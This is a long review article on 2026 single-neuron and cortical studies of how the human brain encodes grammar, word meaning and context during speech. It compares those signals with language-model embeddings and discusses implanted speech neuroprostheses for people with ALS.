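Nastase and colleagues describe three checks used in earlier studies of listening. Researchers replaced the contextual embeddings with static ones, which contain no information about neighbouring words, left out pairs of words that very often occur together, and removed the part of the brain activity that the preceding words could explain. Early prediction survived all three checks, but Nastase and colleagues write that its nature is still debated. The accounts of Cai's study don't mention any of these checks. Speakers must do some planning before they talk, but it is unclear how much of this signal is planning.

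### Swapped sentences and meaningless words

The two control tests with altered text supported the context result. According to Dolan, the language models could no longer predict the neurons' firing when the sentences were swapped or the words were meaningless.

Swapping sentences shows that the match depends on what the person was saying, because the swapped sentences should have worked too if any English sentence would do. But random swapping, like shuffling, would also remove a match caused by slow drift.

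The test with meaningless words may be more informative. If the team replaced words one for one, the number of words stayed the same, and each word's embedding would still contain its position. Hadidi and colleagues had found that position and word rate could explain most of the match between language models and three sets of brain recordings. If those properties had produced the match in Cai's study, some of it should have remained after the substitution.

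This control would be more convincing if the team fitted new encoding models to the nonsense text, but Dolan doesn't say whether it did. Language models produce unusual embeddings for nonsense, so encoding models fitted to real text could fail simply because these embeddings were unlike any in the original data. The control also applies only to the language-model embeddings. The team used the parser's labels to identify the 16 per cent of neurons tuned to depth, so position could still explain those neurons' responses.

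### Similarity to language models

Mass General Brigham says the team found that human neurons and large language models "process language in similar ways". Наука и жизнь reports that the researchers see the resemblance in how both use context, which suggests a narrower claim.

Nastase and colleagues are sympathetic to such comparisons but note their limits. If a weighted sum of an embedding's numbers predicts brain activity, the two contain some of the same information, but the brain does not necessarily use a similar architecture or algorithm. A thermometer reading can partly predict how crowded a beach is because both depend on the weather, but a thermometer and a crowd work in different ways.

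The study's other main finding is also evidence against a close resemblance between individual human neurons and the units of a language model. A model's units typically respond to a mixture of features, and the same units carry both grammar and meaning. If human neurons mostly specialise in one or the other, they differ from the model's units. The two systems could still resemble each other as whole populations, since a group of specialised units can carry the same information as a group of units with mixed responses.

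Language models and human brains may also differ in how they handle word order. *Human brains track who did what to whom* (Dolan, 2026) reports on an fMRI study that used sentences with the same words but different meanings, such as "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". The study suggested that language models organise the meaning of such sentences differently from people. This does not contradict Cai's data, because fMRI cannot show what single neurons do. But the study concerns who did what to whom, which the dependency labels for subject and object also usually capture.

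### Left, right and next door

Neurons tuned to language were scattered across the frontal and temporal lobes. Sares reports that grammar neurons appeared in both hemispheres but that the most predictive ones were on the left. Dolan also reports significantly stronger responses on the left. This fits evidence from brain injuries that language depends mainly on the left side in most people.

The difference is in how strongly the neurons responded, not how many responded. Ojemann had found similar shares of responsive neurons in the two hemispheres when patients named pictures. Both results could be right if the right hemisphere has many language neurons with weaker tuning.

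The accounts don't report how many neurons or patients contributed to each side. The arrays were in different places in different people, so if, for example, only two of the eight patients had arrays on the right, one who gave short, simple answers could account for much of the difference.

The team also compared single neurons with the local field potential at the same site. According to Dolan, the neurons were more precisely tuned, and a site where the field potential responded to a part of speech often had a neuron tuned to something else. Наука и жизнь gives the example of a neuron that handles word meaning among neighbours that track the ends of phrases. Sares suggests that this scattering explains why researchers have struggled to locate grammar by adding up the activity of whole regions.

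A mismatch is plausible, since much of the field potential comes from distant cells. Random error would exaggerate it, however. Suppose the neuron and the field potential at each site actually prefer the same feature out of seven, but each noisy measurement identifies that feature only 60 per cent of the time and otherwise picks one of the other six at random. The two would then agree at this share of sites:

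0.6 × 0.6 + (0.4 × 0.4) / 6 ≈ 0.39

The neurons and the field potential would appear to prefer different features at 61 per cent of sites despite having identical preferences. Researchers can check for this by splitting each recording in half and seeing how often a neuron's preferred feature is the same in both halves. If the two halves match much more often than the neuron and the field potential do, the mismatch is real. The accounts don't mention such a check.

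### Predicting a word and helping to produce it

The recordings cannot establish the claim in Наука и жизнь that the activity of grammar neurons determines whether we say the Russian equivalent of "the cat sits on the table" or a jumbled version of it. A neuron might fire before nouns because it helps to select them, because it receives a copy of a decision that other neurons have made, or because it responds to the word "the". Its activity would predict nouns in all three cases, but in the last two, silencing it need not make nouns harder to say.

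As Ojemann pointed out, recordings identify what takes part in speech, not what is essential to it. Silva, Leonard and colleagues (2026), in *A neural code for generative speech production in human Wernicke's area*, combined recordings with electrical stimulation and an analysis of brain injuries. They found that part of the left superior temporal gyrus becomes active before speech and is necessary for producing it. Their evidence of necessity applies to a patch of cortex containing a great many neurons of different kinds, and does not show what any one of them contributes. Cai's study, by contrast, describes individual neurons but does not test what they do.

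### The limits the authors give

Cai described the study to Dolan as a first map, not a full account, of how single neurons encode language. Cai wants future work to record from more brain regions, study listening and writing as well as speaking, and test other contexts and populations.

The gap on listening is important because the patients heard every question before they answered it. Comparing the same neurons during questions and answers could show which ones are specific to planning speech. Khanna and colleagues made that comparison for speech sounds in 2024.

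Epilepsy may also have affected the results, even though the team chose areas with intact language function. Recordings from people with other illnesses can help show how large that effect is. *Temporal structure of the language hierarchy within small cortical patches* (2026), for instance, uses eight arrays in two people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis.

It is also unclear how long a neuron keeps its tuning. Наука и жизнь notes that the pattern of neural activity representing the same information can change over time, a phenomenon neuroscientists call representational drift. A neuron that fires before nouns this week may not do so next year. Only recordings over months or years could show whether this happens with language, but epilepsy patients usually have their electrodes for days or weeks.

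### Telling words apart and finding the right one

None of the accounts reports that the team reconstructed a sentence from neural activity, identified individual words from an open vocabulary, or tested silent or imagined speech. The closest they come is NIH's statement that the models could distinguish between similar words and phrases.

Telling two words apart is much easier than finding the right word among thousands. If a model used neural activity to score words, and scored the correct word above a randomly chosen wrong one nine times out of ten, about 1,000 wrong words in a vocabulary of 10,000 would still score higher on average.

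## Specialised or shared neurons: other recordings of 2026

Cai's team found that very few neurons carried both grammar and meaning. Some other groups that recorded language activity in 2026 found several kinds of information in the same place. Comparing the results requires knowing whether each group measured activity per cell or per electrode, because an electrode can pick up several cells at once.

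Suppose half the cells in a patch of cortex carry only speech sounds and the other half carry only word meanings. A contact that picks up two cells has a 50 per cent chance of recording both kinds, and a contact that picks up three has a 75 per cent chance. Unless the researchers sort the spikes by cell, most three-cell contacts will appear to carry both sounds and meanings, even though no single cell does.

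### Sounds, syllables and words on the same electrodes

In *Temporal structure of the language hierarchy within small cortical patches*, Gadonneix, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyzed existing recordings from two participants in an implant trial, both with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis. Each person had four 64-electrode Utah arrays, each measuring 3.2 by 3.2 millimetres. Six of the eight arrays were in areas that prepare or control movement. The other two were in area 44, part of Broca's area, the region of the lower frontal lobe that textbooks associate with producing speech.

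The participants read a sentence on a screen, waited for a cue and then tried to say it aloud or mouth it. They attempted about 20,400 sentences containing 121,000 words, more than eleven times as many as Cai's participants spoke. The neural data were the power of the signal at each electrode and counts of how often the voltage crossed a threshold. Gadonneix and colleagues did not sort the spikes into separate neurons.

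They fitted encoding models for phonemes, syllables and words at every electrode, using static embeddings for the syllables and words. In each array, they then listed the ten best-predicted electrodes for phonemes, the ten best for syllables and the ten best for words. On average, 9.3 electrodes were on all three lists. If the lists were unrelated, the expected number would be:

64 × (10/64)³ ≈ 0.24 electrodes

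The overlap is far greater than chance, but electrodes differ in quality. Some are close to active neurons, while others record mostly noise. An electrode with a clean signal will tend to rank high on all three lists, even if its cells respond much more strongly to sounds than to words. The same problem affects the team's finding that the arrays that were best for decoding phonemes were also best for decoding words.

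The features also overlap. The word "cat" always contains the same three sounds, so a cell that responds only to the "k" sound carries some information about which word the person is saying. Gadonneix and colleagues acknowledge that this overlap may have contributed to their result. They argue that the word signal cannot come only from the sounds, because words became decodable well before their phonemes did. But the early peak in word decoding came when the sentence appeared on the screen, and the team suggests that it reflects reading the sentence and retrieving its words. The peak is evidence that motor areas carry information about whole words, but it does not show that the same cells later carry the sounds.

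Single-neuron recordings also suggest that these areas do more than control movement. Xu, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Human precentral gyrus neurons link speech sequences from listening to speaking*, asked people to hear a sentence, wait and then repeat it. Neurons in the precentral gyrus, a strip of cortex traditionally linked to movement, were involved in every phase of the task, including listening and waiting.

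### A code that changes over time

Speakers plan the next word while they are still saying the current one, so the same patch of cortex may have to represent several words at once. In the recordings from the two people with ALS, a word lasted 0.62 seconds on average, but information about it was present for much longer. The period in which a word could be decoded was about three seconds longer before the word began than after.

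If each word always produced the same firing pattern, the patterns for successive words would interfere with one another. In a hypothetical fixed code, cell A would fire for "dog" and cell B for "cat", whether the person was planning the word or saying it. In a code that changes over time, A and B could represent the planned word, while two other cells, C (for "dog") and D (for "cat"), represent the word being spoken.

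| What the speaker is doing | Fixed code (A, B) | Changing code (A, B, C, D) |
|---|---|---|
| Saying "dog", planning "cat" | 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| Saying "cat", planning "dog" | 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |

The fixed code gives the same pattern in both cases, so it loses the order of the words. The changing code, which neuroscientists call *dynamic coding*, keeps it. In real recordings, the pattern shifts gradually rather than jumping between two stages.

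Gadonneix and colleagues looked for a dynamic code by training a decoder on activity at one moment relative to the start of a word and testing it at other moments. With a fixed code, the same decoder should work for as long as the word is represented. But a decoder trained one second before the start of a word failed one second after it, even though a decoder trained at that later time could still identify the word. Decoders worked for an average of about 1.0 seconds for phonemes, 1.6 seconds for syllables and 2.5 seconds for words.

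Each word went through the same sequence of patterns, a little later than the word before it. At any moment, the previous, current and next words were therefore at different stages, which kept them distinct and indicated their order.

Researchers had already found dynamic codes in listeners. The Transmitter's *Shifting neural code powers speech comprehension* describes a study from October 2025 in which Laura Gwilliams of Stanford University and colleagues measured the magnetic fields around the heads of 21 people listening to an audiobook. Those signals come from large areas of the brain, so a changing pattern could simply have been activity moving from one region to another. Gadonneix and colleagues found the same kind of change within all eight arrays, including the two in area 44, so it must also occur within patches a few millimetres wide.

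Their task probably exaggerates how far ahead people plan. The participants had read the whole sentence before they started, so a signal for a later word could be a memory of the text. A word can also be predicted from its neighbours. In the second participant's data, more than 18 per cent of the sentences began with "I", and the team found that this biased the decoding of previous words.

Dynamic coding also makes it harder to tell whether a neuron is specialised. A cell might carry a word's grammar one second before the word and its meaning half a second before. Researchers who tested only one of those moments would classify the cell as a specialist. Cai's figure of about 2 per cent for neurons that carried both could therefore be too low, unless the team compared several time windows.

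### Grammar and context in frontal language areas

Gadonneix and colleagues tested sounds, syllables and words but not grammar. Marin Vargas, Yoon and colleagues tested grammar as well as sounds and words, and reported the work in an October 2026 conference abstract, *Representations spanning phonemes to syntax during speech production at single-neuron resolution*. They used recordings from BrainGate2, the trial that also supplied Gadonneix's data, so the two analyses may share participants.

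Activity recorded by arrays in the ventral precentral gyrus, a motor area, mainly reflected phonemes and movement. Activity in the middle and inferior frontal gyri depended more on abstract features of language. Marin Vargas and colleagues fitted encoding models to 131,000 words that participants said in a sentence-repetition task to find out which features mattered there. The meanings and other properties of single words explained relatively little of the activity, while syntax and a language model's contextual embeddings explained substantially more.

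Repeating a sentence could weaken the signals for meaning, because the speaker does not have to decide what to say. But the team found a similar pattern when participants answered questions about images, so repetition is probably not the whole explanation.

In their abstract, Marin Vargas and colleagues report a "clear anatomical dissociation" between motor and language areas, whereas Gadonneix and colleagues found no clear division of labour. Part of the difference could come from how the teams compared the arrays. Suppose encoding models score 0.50 for phonemes and 0.30 for words in a motor array, and 0.05 for phonemes and 0.10 for words in area 44. Comparing the arrays on each feature, as Gadonneix and colleagues did, shows higher scores in the motor array for both. But within the motor array, phonemes score higher than words, and the reverse is true in area 44, which is closer to what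 Marin Vargas and colleagues describe.

The choice of embeddings may explain more of it. Gadonneix and colleagues found only weak signals for words in area 44, but they used static embeddings, which don't reflect the rest of the sentence. If cells there respond mainly to a word's role in its sentence, static embeddings will miss most of the information they carry. A 2024 study, *Alignment of brain embeddings and artificial contextual embeddings in natural language*, supports this explanation. The researchers recorded from the inferior frontal gyrus, which contains area 44, while three people listened to a podcast. Contextual embeddings matched the activity there better than static ones did.

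However, contextual embeddings also reflect a word's position, and Hadidi and colleagues found that position could account for much of the match between language models and brains. Marin Vargas and colleagues do not mention a control for position. In their abstract, they also do not report effect sizes or the number of participants, or say whether they sorted the spikes by neuron, although the title refers to "single-neuron resolution".

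The weak signal for word meaning is harder to reconcile with the 2024 listening study by Jamali and colleagues, who found neurons tuned to categories of meaning in the middle frontal gyrus. But fewer than one in five of the neurons they recorded were tuned, and those only moderately. If five out of six cells in an array carry no information about meaning, the array's average will be low even if the sixth carries a fair amount.

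One array in the middle frontal gyrus recorded activity tuned to both movement and higher-level features of language. The abstract describes this as an overlap within a "local neural population", which means that the two kinds of tuning occur in cells close together, but not necessarily in the same cells.

### Word meaning and context in the hippocampus

The hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, is best known for its role in memory. Nastase notes in *Open reviews* that researchers usually leave it out of the "core" language network. In 2026, several studies found neurons there that track the meanings of words.

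One of these studies appeared in *Nature Neuroscience*. Ten people with epilepsy listened to recorded stories while the researchers measured single neurons through fine wires, according to Губайловский's *Исследование, основанное на модели LLM, показало, как клетки мозга кодируют значение слов*, a Russian news report from October. The neurons' responses reflected the meanings of words even after the researchers accounted for sounds and grammar. Each word produced a pattern across the whole group of neurons, and no single cell held its meaning.

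The study is probably by Melissa Franch of Baylor College of Medicine and colleagues. *Single neuron encoding of acoustic and linguistic information in the human hippocampus* (Puffay, Franch and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 paper by Franch's team for the finding that the hippocampus encodes word meaning while people listen to stories.

The firing of many neurons might represent a word in the way an embedding does. This idea came from language models, according to *The neural code for semantics during language comprehension*, an Oxford Talks announcement of a talk on this kind of recording. Suppose three neurons fire 5, 1 and 4 spikes for "dog", 5, 3 and 1 for "cat", and 1, 1 and 4 for "hammer". The three counts together identify "dog", but no single count does, because the first is the same for "cat" and the other two are the same for "hammer".

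In a code like this, a single neuron can help represent many unrelated things. *Polysemanticity in Human Hippocampal Neurons* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports such neurons, each responding to many unrelated words. This seems to contradict the older evidence for "concept cells", like the neuron that responded to Jennifer Aniston.

Some of the contradiction may come from differences in how many pictures or words the researchers tested. A neuron that responds to 1 per cent of all concepts will respond to about one picture in a set of 100, so it will seem specialised. The same neuron will respond to about 100 words in a vocabulary of 10,000.

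It is also hard to know which concepts are unrelated for a particular person. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, a 2026 review, describes a hippocampal neuron that responded to an aeroplane and to the actor Leslie Nielsen. Nielsen starred in the film *Airplane!*, so the cell may have been tuned to a single association. A researcher who had never heard of the film would have considered the two concepts unrelated.

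There is evidence for both kinds of coding in bilingual people. *Shared neural geometries for bilingual semantic representations* (*Cell*, 2026, according to Rice University's *How do bilingual brains navigate between languages*) identified possible "translation neurons" in the hippocampus. These cells respond similarly to equivalent words, such as "tierra" and "earth", but they are part of a wider code spread over many neurons.

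Neurons with separate roles can also work together. *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, published in *Nature* in February 2026, examined the hippocampus and neighbouring areas while people answered questions about pictures. Some neurons tracked the picture and a largely separate group tracked the question. Only 50 neurons responded to a specific combination of the two. After the experiment had paired pictures with questions, the firing of picture neurons in one area predicted the firing of question neurons in the hippocampus tens of milliseconds later. Similar links could also connect neurons specialised for grammar with those specialised for meaning, although the picture task did not test language.

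#### A weighted sum of earlier words

In *Linguistic contextualization in the human hippocampus*, Katlowitz, Belanger and colleagues (2026) studied how a neuron's response to a word depends on the words before it. They recorded 356 neurons in ten people with epilepsy, who each heard the same 47 minutes of stories (7,346 words). They could therefore test each neuron on almost ten times as many words as the speakers produced in an average session of Cai's study. The ten people may be the same as those in the *Nature Neuroscience* study, in which case the two results are not independent.

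The team took its hypothesis from *self-attention*, the process by which many language models adjust a word's embedding using the words around it:

response to a word ≈ *w*₀ × (its own embedding) + sum over earlier words *i* of *w*ᵢ × (embedding of word *i*)

Each weight *w* measures how much a word contributes. In the two-number embeddings from the earlier example, the first number stands for money and the second for landscape. "Bank" on its own is (0.5, 0.5), and suppose "boat" is (0, 1). If the weights are 0.6 for "bank" and 0.4 for "boat", the result is (0.3, 0.7), so "bank" now means the side of a river more than a place for money.

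Katlowitz and colleagues report that the neurons' responses fitted such a sum. They also compared the weights with GPT-2's and found an average correlation of 0.23 at the best-matching layer and context length, so the two sets of weights shared about 5 per cent of their variation. The match was significant for 16 per cent of the individual words analyzed, compared with the roughly 5 per cent expected by chance at the usual threshold.

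Part of this result could arise because nearby words in a story tend to be related in meaning. In a story about fishing, for example, "boat", "net" and "river" occur close together and have similar embeddings. The activity of a neuron that responds only to the current word will therefore also correlate with the embeddings of earlier words. Nastase, who reviewed a preprint of the study in *Open reviews*, asked the team to rule this out and noted that the neurons' responses matched upcoming words as well as past ones.

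Nastase found the correlation with GPT-2's weights more interesting, since words just occurring close together would not obviously produce it. But the team inferred those weights with the same procedure they had used for the neurons, rather than reading them directly from the model, so a distortion caused by the order of words in the stories could appear in both sets. In a check on a fifth of the test data, the effect of earlier words was no longer significant, which Katlowitz and colleagues attribute to the smaller sample. They also warn that the similarity of neighbouring words can create false positives.

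The subtitle of the preprint, *Attention is all you need (in the brain)*, called the effect "semantic contextualization". Nastase questioned whether the effect was only semantic, because some of the neurons tracked a word's position in its clause, and suggested "linguistic contextualization" instead. The published title uses that phrase.

Some of these position neurons steadily increased or decreased their firing as a clause went on. Others followed a repeating cycle, much as some language models represent position with waves of different lengths. The steady changes explained only 1.5 per cent of the variance in neural activity, but that is enough to matter for Cai's results. It corresponds to a correlation of about 0.12 between a neuron's activity and position, and in a session of 750 words, any correlation above about 0.07 is significant at the 5 per cent level. If the frontal and temporal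 lobes contain similar neurons, some of them could pass a test for constituency depth, because depth tends to rise with position.

In both of these story studies, participants only listened. *Mirror manifolds*, a preprint on hippocampal neurons, examined conversation, in which "my hand" means something different depending on who says it. Its title describes the codes for speaking and listening as "partially overlapping". In December 2026, the Russian news site REGIONS.ru reported that a Baylor study in *Nature Communications*, possibly the published version of this preprint, had found that hippocampal neurons encode word meaning during both speaking and listening.

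### Stimulation and injury in Wernicke's area

Unlike the groups above, Silva and colleagues tested for causation as well as correlation in a study published in *Science* in November 2026. They focused on the left posterior superior temporal gyrus, a part of Wernicke's area that ranges in size from a bean to a nickel, according to National Geographic.

When patients recited sentences, activity in this patch rose about a quarter of a second before each word. The patients struggled to produce words when the researchers disrupted the patch with electrical stimulation during surgery. The team also analyzed brain damage in the area and concluded that the patch is necessary for producing speech.

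Evidence from stimulation and from injury has different weaknesses. Stimulation can spread to neighbouring tissue and passing nerve fibres, so the disruption may come from elsewhere. But it is brief, and researchers choose where to apply it. Brain damage often extends beyond the area of interest, and the brain may reorganise afterwards, but the damaged tissue no longer works. These weaknesses are less likely to explain both results than either one alone.

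The timing helps rule out the traditional explanation that patients with damage to this region speak badly because they cannot understand their own speech. Müge Özker Sertel of Radboud University, who was not involved in the work, told National Geographic that the early activity strengthens the case that the region helps generate words and does not just monitor speech.

Silva and colleagues also found that the patch represents features of whole words, not their individual sounds or the movements needed to say them. Activity was stronger for complex words such as "caterpillar" than for simple ones such as "cat", and stronger for familiar words than for unfamiliar ones. Word length alone is unlikely to explain both effects, because familiar words tend to be short. If activity increased with length, it should usually have been weaker for them.

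This patch lies within the gyrus where Leonard and colleagues had found neurons tuned to the speech sounds people heard. A region that also serves listening can therefore contain a part specialised for producing words. Leigh Hochberg, a neurologist who was not involved in Silva's study but co-authored the Marin Vargas abstract, told National Geographic that assigning one function to a whole area is probably "a substantial oversimplification". The results do not show whether individual cells in the patch are specialised, because stimulation and injury affect all of them together.

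### Apparent and real disagreements

The studies differ in almost every respect that could affect the result.

| Study | Region | Task | Unit | Features tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai's team | Frontal and temporal cortex | Free conversation | Sorted neurons | Grammar, meaning, context |
| Gadonneix and colleagues | Motor areas and area 44 | Reading a sentence, then trying to say it | Electrodes | Phonemes, syllables, words without context |
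| Marin Vargas and colleagues | Motor areas, middle and inferior frontal gyri | Repeating sentences, answering questions about images | Not stated | Phonemes, movement, word properties, syntax, context |
| *Nature Neuroscience* study, as told by Губайловский | Hippocampus | Listening to stories | Sorted neurons | Meaning, with sound and grammar accounted for |
| Katlowitz and colleagues | Hippocampus | Listening to stories | Sorted neurons | Position, meaning, earlier words |
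| Silva and colleagues | Left posterior superior temporal gyrus | Reciting sentences | Patch of cortex | Whole words, sounds, movements |

Cai's claim rests on testing sorted cortical neurons for both grammar and meaning and counting how many carried both. None of the other five studies repeats this test. Gadonneix and colleagues did not test grammar, and their electrodes could have mixed the signals of specialised cells. The hippocampal result on distributed meaning is also compatible with Cai's, because a word's meaning can be spread over many neurons even if none of them carries grammar. The researchers also removed the influence of grammar before looking for meaning.

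Having less data could also make neurons look more specialised in Cai's study. Gadonneix and colleagues had about 60,000 words per person, some 80 times as many as in one of Cai's sessions. Because the smallest detectable effect shrinks with the square root of the number of words, their analysis could in principle detect effects about nine times weaker. A neuron that responds strongly to grammar and weakly to meaning would look mixed in the larger dataset but specialised in the smaller one. The real advantage is less than ninefold because an electrode can pick up different cells from one session to the next.

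The disagreement over how the frontal lobe is organised is more substantial. Gadonneix and colleagues conclude that motor areas carry sounds and words together, while Marin Vargas and colleagues conclude that these areas favour sounds and movement. Differences in scoring and embeddings may explain the disagreement, but neither team has shown that they do. Researchers could check by putting phonemes, static embeddings and contextual embeddings into a single model of the same recordings and removing one at a time, as Leonard and colleagues did for speech sounds. If word embeddings add nothing in motor areas once phonemes are in the model, most of the apparent mixing there arises because words are made of sounds.

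The findings also differ on when and where a word first appears. National Geographic describes the patch in Wernicke's area as producing a "blueprint" that goes to a planning centre connected to the motor cortex. Silva and colleagues saw activity in that patch a quarter of a second before a word, yet Gadonneix and colleagues could decode words from motor areas seconds earlier. If the motor areas already contain information about the word, it is unclear what the blueprint adds. Perhaps people who have read a sentence and are waiting to say it hold its words in memory, and the temporal lobe supplies each word again when it is time to say it. Testing this would require recordings from both places in the same person, preferably in conversation, where there is no text to remember.

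## From the finding to devices that restore speech

NIH writes that knowledge from the June study could lead to technology that turns neural activity into speech "beyond current capabilities". An implanted device called a speech neuroprosthesis can already turn the neural activity of a person who cannot speak into text or sound. A man with ALS has used one at home to talk with his family and keep a full-time job. His device detects his attempts to move his mouth rather than reading grammar or meaning from his brain, and a language model supplies the grammar. Signals like those Cai's team found would improve such a device only if they carried information that the language model cannot work out from the words alone.

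### From attempted speech to text

Willett, Kunz and colleagues (2023), in *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis*, describe the design that most later systems follow. Their participant, a woman with ALS known as T12, could still make sounds, but her speech was no longer intelligible. She had two Utah arrays in the speech motor cortex, which controls the lips, tongue, jaw and larynx. When she tried to say a sentence, the system went through three steps:

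1. Software counted spikes and measured signal power at each of 128 electrodes, without sorting the spikes into single neurons.
2. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network used these measurements to estimate the probability of each phoneme.
3. A language model combined those probabilities with statistics on which words tend to follow one another in English, and chose the likeliest sentence.

To train the network, T12 attempted sentences shown on a screen, reaching a total of 10,850 by the last day. Nobody could mark when each sound began, so the team used a training method that needs only the order of the sounds.

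Suppose a user tries to say "It's cold, bring my coat". The sounds "k" and "g" use the same tongue position, and Willett and colleagues found that the network tended to confuse sounds that people make in similar ways. Say the network gives the first sound of the last word a 60 per cent chance of being "g" and a 40 per cent chance of being "k", and reads the other sounds correctly. On the neural evidence alone, the word is "goat". But suppose the language model gives "coat" a probability of 0.02 after "It's cold, bring my", and "goat" a probability of 0.0001. Multiplying the two kinds of evidence gives:

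coat: 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.008

goat: 0.6 × 0.0001 = 0.00006

"Coat" is favored by 133 to 1. Real systems use the same principle, but they compare whole sentences and adjust how much weight the language model gets.

The same correction produces the wrong word when the speaker means "goat". Even if the network gives "g" a probability of 95 per cent, the scores are 0.001 for "coat" and 0.000095 for "goat", so the score for "coat" is still more than 10 times higher. Because the result is fluent English, a listener has no reason to doubt it.

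Researchers usually measure accuracy by the *word error rate*, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the intended sentence. With a vocabulary of 50 words, T12's phoneme error rate was 21.4 per cent and the word error rate was 9.1 per cent. With 125,000 words, the phoneme error rate was slightly lower, at 19.7 per cent, but the word error rate rose to 23.8 per cent because the larger vocabulary contained far more words that sound alike. When Willett and colleagues later applied a better language model to the same neural data, the word error rate fell from 23.8 to 17.4 per cent.

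### From the first trials to daily use

T12 communicated at 62 words per minute, compared with the previous brain-computer interface record of 18 and about 160 in natural conversation. The review *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* describes another participant from that period, who had severe limb and vocal paralysis and reached 78 words per minute with a word error rate of 25 per cent. That system produced text, a synthetic voice and an animated face on a screen.

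A year later, a team at the University of California, Davis, reported much lower error rates in *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* (2024). Their participant, a man with ALS, had four arrays in his speech motor cortex, twice as many as T12 had there. He needed 30 minutes of training to use a 50-word vocabulary and another 1.4 hours to use one of 125,000 words.

*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) followed the same man for nearly two years. The table shows his results beside T12's.

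| Trial | Vocabulary | Word error rate | Words per minute | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, 2023 | 50 | 9.1% | 62 | Five test days |
| Stanford, 2023 | 125,000 | 23.8% | 62 | Five test days |
| UC Davis, 2024 | 50 | 0.4% | Not stated | First day of use |
| UC Davis, 2024 | 125,000 | 9.8%, later 2.5% | About 32 in conversation | Second day, then beyond eight months |
| UC Davis, 2026, copying sentences with voice | 125,000 | Under 1% | 31 | Tests over about 19 months |
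| UC Davis, 2026, copying sentences silently | 125,000 | 3.5% | 50 | Tests over about 19 months |

NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* (2026) identifies the man as Casey Harrell. His carers learned to connect the equipment, a task that took about 20 minutes a day, and he then used it without researchers present. Over 3,800 hours he produced 183,060 sentences and almost 2 million words, at an average of 56 words per minute. With his earlier methods, a head-controlled mouse and carers skilled at interpreting his speech, he had managed between six and seven words per minute. The figure of 2.7 million words reported in the press comes from a prize announcement quoted in Luciano's *Researcher honored for AI brain implant that helps restore speech in ALS*, and probably includes later use.

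The error rates in the table come from sentences that Harrell copied from a screen. When he chose his own words, there was no script to check them against, so he rated each sentence himself. He rated 53.3 per cent as completely correct and 26.1 per cent as mostly correct, by which he meant that at least about two thirds of the words were right. He corrected another 12.9 per cent using his eyes or a brain-controlled cursor. He rated "he was also creating a video game for killer whales" as only mostly correct, and because the sentence is good English, only he could know that some of the words were wrong.

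These ratings suggest that the device was less accurate in conversation than in the copying tests. His sentences averaged 10.7 words. If errors were independent, the 96.5 per cent word accuracy he reached when copying silently would make about 68 per cent of sentences completely correct (0.965^10.7 ≈ 0.68). The actual 53 per cent corresponds to a word accuracy of about 94 per cent, or less if errors clustered. Older versions of the decoder account for part of the gap, because the team introduced its most accurate one only after day 600. Card and colleagues also found that accuracy depended on fatigue, speaking speed and topic. Topic matters because a language model is weakest when someone says something unusual.

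Harrell can use the device only at home because its wires pass through his skin to a cart of computers. He is one person, and others may get different results. In September 2026 Paradromics, a company in Austin, Texas, announced that the first person with its fully implanted device had chosen her own words in real time and talked to her grandchildren by phone.

Text also loses the intonation of speech. Luciano reports that in 2025 the Davis group introduced a system that turns neural activity directly into a voice after about 30 milliseconds and captures intonation, so a user can ask a question or stress a word. The Straits Times' *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* (2026) describes a second participant, a 58-year-old trained singer who had gradually lost her voice to ALS. She sang a musical scale with the implant.

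### Training the whole system at once

In the three-step design, engineers train the phoneme network and the language model separately, so improving the phoneme network does not always improve the final sentence. The phoneme step also discards any information in the neural signal that isn't about sounds. If some electrodes picked up information about a word's meaning, the language model would not receive it.

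*A Cross-Species Neural Foundation Model for End-to-End Speech Decoding* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called BIT that avoids this. A neural network converts the recordings into lists of numbers and passes them directly to a language model that was also trained on audio. The team can then train both parts together to produce the right sentence.

Few people have arrays in their speech motor cortex, so recordings are scarce. Zhang and colleagues therefore first trained the network on 98 hours of recordings from people and 269 hours from monkeys, many of them making arm movements. The network had to fill in hidden stretches of neural activity, a task that needs no labels. This training helped most with imagined speech, for which there were only a few hundred labelled sentences per person. It cut word errors in imagined speech by 39 to 45 per cent compared with a network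 trained from scratch. The human recordings helped more than those from monkeys.

On a public test that uses T12's recordings, BIT reduced the word error rate for end-to-end systems from 24.69 to 10.22 per cent. But the same network did better in the older design, which has a phoneme step and a separate language model, with an error rate of 5.10 per cent. On Harrell's recordings, the error rate was 7.76 per cent end to end and 1.76 per cent with the phoneme step. All four BIT results combine the outputs of several trained copies of the network.

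BIT is also not yet suitable for live use. It took 0.95 seconds per sentence end to end, against 0.24 seconds for the older design, and its network uses neural activity from later in the sentence to interpret earlier parts. Zhang and colleagues say that the language model needs much more labelled data to outperform the older approach. Their results therefore do not yet suggest that removing the phoneme step recovers useful information about grammar or meaning. However, the arrays were in motor cortex, where there may be little such information to recover.

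### What signals for grammar and meaning might add

The clearest potential benefit is for people whose speech motor cortex is damaged, because present devices depend on that tissue. T16, a participant in a 2025 study, had lost most of her speech to a stroke in the brainstem, which carries commands from the cortex to the muscles. Her cortex could still produce those commands. A stroke in the speech motor cortex itself could leave the phoneme network with no signals to decode, even if the person still knows which words to say. A device for that person would need signals from elsewhere, perhaps from the part of Wernicke's area that Silva and colleagues studied.

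A direct attempt to read speech from another language area has already failed. T12 had two further arrays in area 44, part of Broca's area. Willett and colleagues could identify which of 50 words she was attempting with 94 per cent accuracy, using one second of activity from her motor cortex. When they tried to identify words, single phonemes and mouth movements from area 44, accuracy stayed below 12 per cent. The team left those arrays out of the sentence decoder.

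That test used single words, so it could not detect signals that appear only in sentences. Marin Vargas and colleagues later found that syntax and context explained more of the activity in frontal language areas than the properties of single words did. But a device needs to identify words, and knowing a word's grammatical role still leaves thousands of candidates.

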